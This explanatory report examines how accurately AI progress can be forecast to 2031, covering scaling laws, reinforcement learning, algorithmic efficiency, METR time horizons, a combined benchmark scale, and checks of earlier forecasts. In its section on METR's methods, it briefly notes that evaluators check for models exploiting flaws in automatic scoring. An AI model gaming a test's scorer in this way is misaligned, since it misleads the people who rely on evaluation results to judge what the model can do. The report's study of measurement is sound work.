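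More flexible methods make better predictions. Scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale, while others level off and a few fall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned how scores tend to develop from the training histories of openly available models. On 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that groups test questions by difficulty, extrapolates only the groups that follow a clear trend, and uses those to estimate the score on the whole test.

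An average error of two to four points would be good enough for most planning, but researchers measured it on existing tests, using models built in broadly familiar ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked what happens as methods change. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score a well-made model can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. With 10^24 FLOPs, it can reach about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems. Limits fitted to earlier models held to within 2% for later models on four of six tests. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so a forecast based on the older models would have been too low.

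The mathematics result is more worrying for a five-year forecast, because developers have put much of their effort into mathematics since pre-training stopped being the main source of progress. All these methods also need smaller models that sometimes succeed, but a forecaster looking at 2031 is mostly interested in tasks that today's models nearly always fail, and in tests nobody has written yet.

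### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers improve models through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The loss formula does not cover this stage.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) looking for an equivalent law. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

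pass rate = S + (T − S) / (1 + (M/C)^g)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, S is the starting pass rate, and T is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and g sets how steep the curve is. If g is 1, for example, the model has made 91% of its gain when C is ten times M. Another tenfold increase in compute adds only 8% of the total gain.

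Khatri's team tested the curve on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. This is impressive but covers only a doubling of compute, while a five-year forecast has to cover at least a several-hundredfold increase. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested curves of this type on other models and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

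The ceiling also moves when developers change the method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. Larger models also had higher ceilings. Some methods that looked better with a small amount of computing power fell behind with a large amount. A flattening curve therefore shows that one method is nearing its limit on one model and one set of problems, and a developer may be able to make further gains by changing any of the three.

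Part of the recent progress came from a rapid increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning, which can't continue at the same pace. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Starting from R1-Zero's share, one tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pre-training compute, and a second would bring it to 375%. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole training budget.

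Skill gained in one subject does not reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A forecaster who knew the training data and the mathematics scores would still not have known whether a model's other scores would rise or fall.

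### More attempts, longer reasoning and tools

Using more computing power to run a trained model increases what it can do. The simplest way is to let the model try repeatedly. Cheng's team found that the Qwen model, before any reinforcement learning, solved 3.8% of problems in a puzzle called BoxNet in one attempt and 34.0% within 1,024 attempts.

If the model had a 3.8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. It failed on about two-thirds, so its chance on those must be close to zero, and a few thousand more attempts would probably add little. Repeated attempts also require some way to recognise a correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

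Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the BoxNet results to 9.9% in one attempt and 51.0% within 1,024. More often, though, and especially in mathematics, the trained model did better in one attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 than the original model. Cheng's team found that the trained model used fewer different reasoning strategies per question. Still, in 12.7% of its answers it used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the 16 answers they sampled from the original model. Reinforcement learning seems largely to make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, evaluators can get some warning of a new capability by giving a model many attempts and looking for rare successes.

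Models can also use extra compute to reason for longer within a single attempt. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, although reasoning models cost substantially more to run. The estimate comes from benchmarks in science and mathematics, where long reasoning helps most.

Agent software adds to this by letting a model run commands, read the results and try again, so it can find and fix mistakes that would ruin a single answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a rough 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson and colleagues that individual improvements made after pre-training usually raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Someone could correctly predict the compute used in a 2031 training run and still miss several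 improvements of that size.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures this reduction. If developers needed 100 units of compute last year to reach some level of performance and need 25 this year, efficiency has improved fourfold.

One way to estimate how quickly AI models become more efficient is to choose a level of performance and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models have both a known compute figure and comparable scores, so the estimates can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

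The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year.

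*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that a year of better methods raises the scores of leading models as much as using about 6 times the compute would. The paper combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. Among models built with the same methods, the score rises by a roughly constant amount, *k*, whenever compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The paper estimates *k* at 0.168 and finds that better methods alone raised leading models' scores by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about 6 times.

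This result depends heavily on *k*, which appears inside an exponent. Ho's team had enough data to measure *k* for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The estimated annual improvement is 4 times using one family, 5 times using another and 20 times using the newest. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 time (no improvement) to 50 times.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that developers cut the compute needed to match existing capabilities by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including through better post-training. Much of that may come from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Because somebody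 has to build the larger model first, a catch-up rate probably overstates how quickly efficiency advances the frontier.

At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the training data and model size fixed and estimates only about 1.6 times a year. That excludes better training data, which may be the largest source of improvement. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment from September 2026 that separated improvements in models since GPT-2 from improvements in training text since 2019. On a reading of the result that the podcast calls naive, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from finding, filtering and choosing better text.

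Epoch AI's review of the evidence gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. An interval that wide is probably appropriate. The best guess is higher than most of the estimates for pre-training because it also includes gains in post-training, for which hardly any public data exist.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. They found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

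Most of the other improvements tested saved less than half the compute and did not become more valuable in larger runs. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain over the LSTM was 7.9 times rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach's team extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer and Hoffmann's better balance between network size and the amount of training text. For a small run of 10^16 FLOPs, the total improvement would be only about 20 times. But the team's largest networks had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the results are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude that nobody tested. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with computing power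 is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach's team considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. These models are about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so relative to that baseline, efficiency stops improving once developers have adopted the design. The same series improves by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM.

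If much of the past improvement in efficiency came from methods that help only in large training runs, slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop improving unless training compute keeps growing, however good the algorithms become. It also offers a less pessimistic explanation of Gundlach's result. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and they might look for other methods if compute stopped growing.

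### Effective compute over five years

Forecasters often multiply compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year to get *effective compute*, the amount of compute developers would have needed to get the same result with the base year's methods. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over five years if compute grew threefold or fivefold a year and efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year.

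| | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3 times a year | 59,000-fold | 1.9 million-fold |
| Compute grows 5 times a year | 760,000-fold | 24 million-fold |

The highest figure is about 400 times the lowest. Disagreement about compute accounts for a factor of 13, and disagreement about efficiency for a factor of 32. Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of 10 times a year for effective compute, which they call conservative. At that rate, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold over five years.

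Even the 400-fold gap understates the uncertainty, because 3 to 6 is a narrow range for efficiency. Epoch AI's interval is 2 to 50 times a year, which at constant rates would produce a gap of nearly ten million-fold after five years from efficiency alone. If efficiency gains depend on scale, the two rates will also tend to be high together or low together, making the top-left and bottom-right figures in the table more likely than if the rates were independent.

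These figures measure growth in effective compute, not capability. A 59,000-fold increase in effective compute does not make a model 59,000 times better, and a path that reaches 24 million-fold does not produce a model 400 times more capable than one on the slower path. Genewein and colleagues think capability could grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially if effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

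On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. A 400-fold difference in effective compute is therefore worth only about one point, which is about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two forecasters who disagreed only about these growth rates would expect models in 2031 that are about one point apart.

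## How are capability trends measured, and how far can they be extended?

A point on the scale of Ho and colleagues has no everyday meaning, so a forecast of "one point more" is hard to plan with. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to picture, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. Forecasters use both measures to project AI progress, and the two can be roughly converted into each other.

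### Timing people and testing models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run.

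METR measures the human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and receive the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to slow attempts than the ordinary average does. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

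The people METR hires are new to each task, so an engineer who already knew the code would often be faster. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

Each model gets six attempts at every task, using agent software. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

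p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges the formula to find the task length for any chosen success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If β is 0.6, the success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the same model's 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours.

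A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks belonged to which group could use the model much more effectively than the average suggests.

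A 50% success rate is still a low standard, as Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. It may be good enough when a person can easily check the result and try again, but not when a mistake deletes a customer's records. For the model with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 1, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, which METR (2026) estimates would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at high reliability to do so too.

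### Running out of long tasks

The table shows how quickly the 50% horizon has risen. METR published all but the last value in January 2026. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so its current values for the older models may differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
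| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. A wide interval means that a different set of similar tasks could have produced a very different estimate.

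The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than five times the estimate. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Marcus gives a horizon of sixteen hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its existing tasks.

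METR had tried to prevent this problem in January, the month before Opus 4.6 came out. It enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). That narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. But people had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks of between 16 hours and five days. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. Three people attempting one five-day task would use 15 working days to produce one human completion time, and METR's average would leave out anyone who failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff guessed that horizons on this kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubted that METR could build the tasks needed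 to confirm it. The horizon was 12 hours in February, so it would have to double about every three months to reach 100 hours by then.

METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

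The human times are another source of error. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in those times could affect METR's results. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

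An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by only about five months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

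### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. A test on which every model scores near zero cannot distinguish between them, and neither can one that has reached *saturation*, where all the best models score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues' solution was to combine many tests of different difficulty. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

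C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%.

Ho's team estimated these values from 1,324 scores from 179 models. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula reproduced the scores as closely as possible. The method works because the tests have models in common. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one and the latest both took a hard test, the program can compare the old model with the latest even though they never took the same test. The team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of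 common-sense reasoning, to zero to give the scale a reference point.

By late 2025, the capability of leading models was rising by about 0.55 points a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored about that much higher than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI applies the same method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses larger numbers for convenience.

Ho's team also compared their scores with METR's horizons and found a close relationship:

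time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each additional point multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The 400-fold disagreement about effective compute in 2031 amounts to about one point, so it corresponds to tasks about 40 times as long. At 0.55 points a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months.

A single number cannot describe every model well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on a test that involves images. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the choice of tests affects the result in arbitrary ways. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. Ho's team suspect that their method makes the newest tests look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

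Combining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. Once the best models approach full marks on every test in the collection, researchers can tell from the results that the models are very capable, but not how capable. METR had the same problem with Opus 4.6.

### Faster growth since 2024

METR's original measurements of models from 2019 to early 2025 showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. With the enlarged set of tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the current rate at about 10-fold a year, up from 3-fold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

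Some of this acceleration came from changing the tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set, so progress looks about a fifth faster on the new one. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably represent a slightly different range of difficulty.

Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

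Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, mostly through the easy range. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect the tasks more than the models. This can't explain the later rise from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve with Opus 4.6, which took just under a year and amounts to doubling about every three months. Using the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of between two and five months.

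Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in benchmark scores. When they allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit had growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year in April 2024. Converted into time horizons, the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3, close to METR's results. Their detection method is prone to false alarms, and it found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But the benchmarks cover many subjects besides software, so their agreement with METR's data makes it less likely that the acceleration is an accident of which tasks were chosen.

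Reasoning models probably explain much of the change. Ho's team calculated that a straight-line projection made in September 2024, just before these models spread, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But the trend changed a few months before that September, so reasoning models may not explain all of it.

The 2026 data show no sign of a slowdown. Mythos Preview looked like a sudden leap on METR's graph, although Marcus notes that it was close to the ECI trend. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR findings reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* How much AI-assisted research contributed to this is disputed. A doubling time of about four months fits most of the recent evidence. Seven months now looks too slow, but it could still prove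 right as an average over the next five years if compute growth slows.

### Five years of doubling

The table starts from an assumed 80% horizon of 3 hours for the best models in April 2026 and extends the two doubling times for five years. The starting value is slightly cautious, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
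|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 1 |
| April 2027 | 10 hours | 24 hours | 2.4 |
| April 2028 | 32 hours | 192 hours | 6 |
| April 2029 | 106 hours | 1,500 hours | 14 |
| April 2030 | 350 hours | 12,300 hours | 35 |
| April 2031 | 1,100 hours | 98,000 hours | 86 |

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, so the slower path ends with tasks that would take a person nearly seven months, and the faster path ends with tasks that would take 49 years.

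After a year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4, which is less than the uncertainty in many of METR's measurements. The ratio between them then doubles about every nine months. As with compute, an error in the starting value does not compound. Starting from 4 hours instead of 3 raises every number in the table by a third. Errors in measuring today's models therefore matter for a one-year forecast, but over five years the main source of error is the growth rate.

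The statistical uncertainty in a single estimate of the growth rate is enough to make a five-year forecast unreliable. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over five years, the two ends of that interval give horizons that differ by a factor of 53. Using the trend since 2024 instead of the trend since 2019 changes the forecast by a factor of more than 2,000.

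The two paths again differ less when compared by date. The 80% horizon reaches a working month in March 2028 on the faster path and around September 2029 on the slower one, a year and a half later.

Both paths also assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. METR had seen no slowdown, so it did not use an S-shaped curve, which levels off. Data from before a slowdown are a very poor guide to where the ceiling is, and small differences in the measurements would give very different estimates. The exponential's good fit so far is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay exponential until 2031.

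The largest numbers in the table also lose their practical meaning. A person who began a 98,000-hour task in April 2026 and worked on it full time would finish in 2075, so METR could never time anyone on it. People complete projects of that size by dividing them among a team, but METR doesn't count work that divides easily as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. There may be few tasks that need 49 years of work and cannot be split up.

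METR has a similar worry about much shorter horizons. All its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do what an engineer could do in three years alone, or with the help of colleagues, and the difference is large. Reasonable people could extend METR's set of tasks in different ways and get quite different trends.

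### A thousand times as long, or as capable?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) draws the much stronger conclusion from the seven-month doubling time that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable" as they are today. Six years contain just over ten seven-month periods, and ten doublings do make a factor of about 1,000. But that factor applies to the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, not to its capabilities in general.

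An engineer who can finish a 1,000-hour project is more capable than one who can manage only a one-hour repair, but not 1,000 times as capable in any useful sense. The longer project may require better planning, a better memory for earlier decisions and the ability to notice mistakes before they spread, but none of these has to be 1,000 times better.

On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, a 1,000-fold longer horizon corresponds to a gain of 1.9 points, a little less than twice the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The same progress can therefore look explosive or steady, depending on the unit, and neither unit measures how much it will matter. Two more steps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could transform many occupations, but the 1,000-fold figure is not evidence that they would.

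O'Neill and colleagues rightly acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. A separate problem is that it is a trend in task length, and would remain so even if it applied to all real work.

### Work without clear answers

Tasks that a program can score leave out much of what people do at work. Witkin lists several differences from real work that METR's own researchers acknowledge: the models in the tests don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and their mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that their success rate dropped substantially when they were scored on the quality of the whole result. Code can pass all its automatic tests, for example, and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it.

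Time horizons also vary between subjects. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but designing good experiments is an important part of AI research, and progress on coding may be a poor predictor of that skill.

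Data from inside AI companies give a better idea of the gap's size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

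Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because the companies' task times are based on their own experts, who work faster than the newcomers METR hires.

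If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay progress on real work by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the growth rate measured on benchmarks is too high for real work, and forecasts based on it become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

OpenAI's figures support Naam on tasks that agents complete reliably, but not on tasks they complete half the time. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, with three and six hours as rough task lengths, gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17 over the same period. The agents apparently became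 able to do many more long tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Seven months of data from one company are far too little to support a five-year forecast, but if the 80% horizon kept growing at that pace, it would still be only about three hours in late 2031.

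## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Some published numerical forecasts of AI progress can now be checked because their dates have passed. Most of these were made only a year or two ahead. On the whole, forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue would rise. They were more accurate about jobs and economic growth, where little has changed so far.

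### 421 forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped review the 421 responses, describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Value around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
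|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
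| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact, though some respondents probably benefited from newer data. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. Those who answered after the update had to predict a rise of about 17 points instead of 39.

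Respondents' worst benchmark forecasts were for Cybench, where they guessed too low. Judging by the few dozen people who explained their answers, some had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents guessed too high. They argued that companies were competing hard on that test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and can't fully explain why the best score stopped at 81%.

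The revenue forecast was off by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Many had reasonably doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training.

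People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than others did, but their predictions were no more accurate. A year of results therefore did not show which group was more likely to be right about 2030.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts who had chosen to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted the views of the people governments would consult, so in June 2025 it began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has 60 *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

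In the first surveys, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues defined saturation as a score of 90%, and only 23% of the experts expected it by 2030. The best score passed 90% in 2026.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader commented on the Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

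In April and May 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times out of five) that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

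The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. That matched the trend METR had found in its original data, but the trend was a year out of date. By 2026 the evidence favoured a doubling time nearer four months, which would have given a little over 6 hours.

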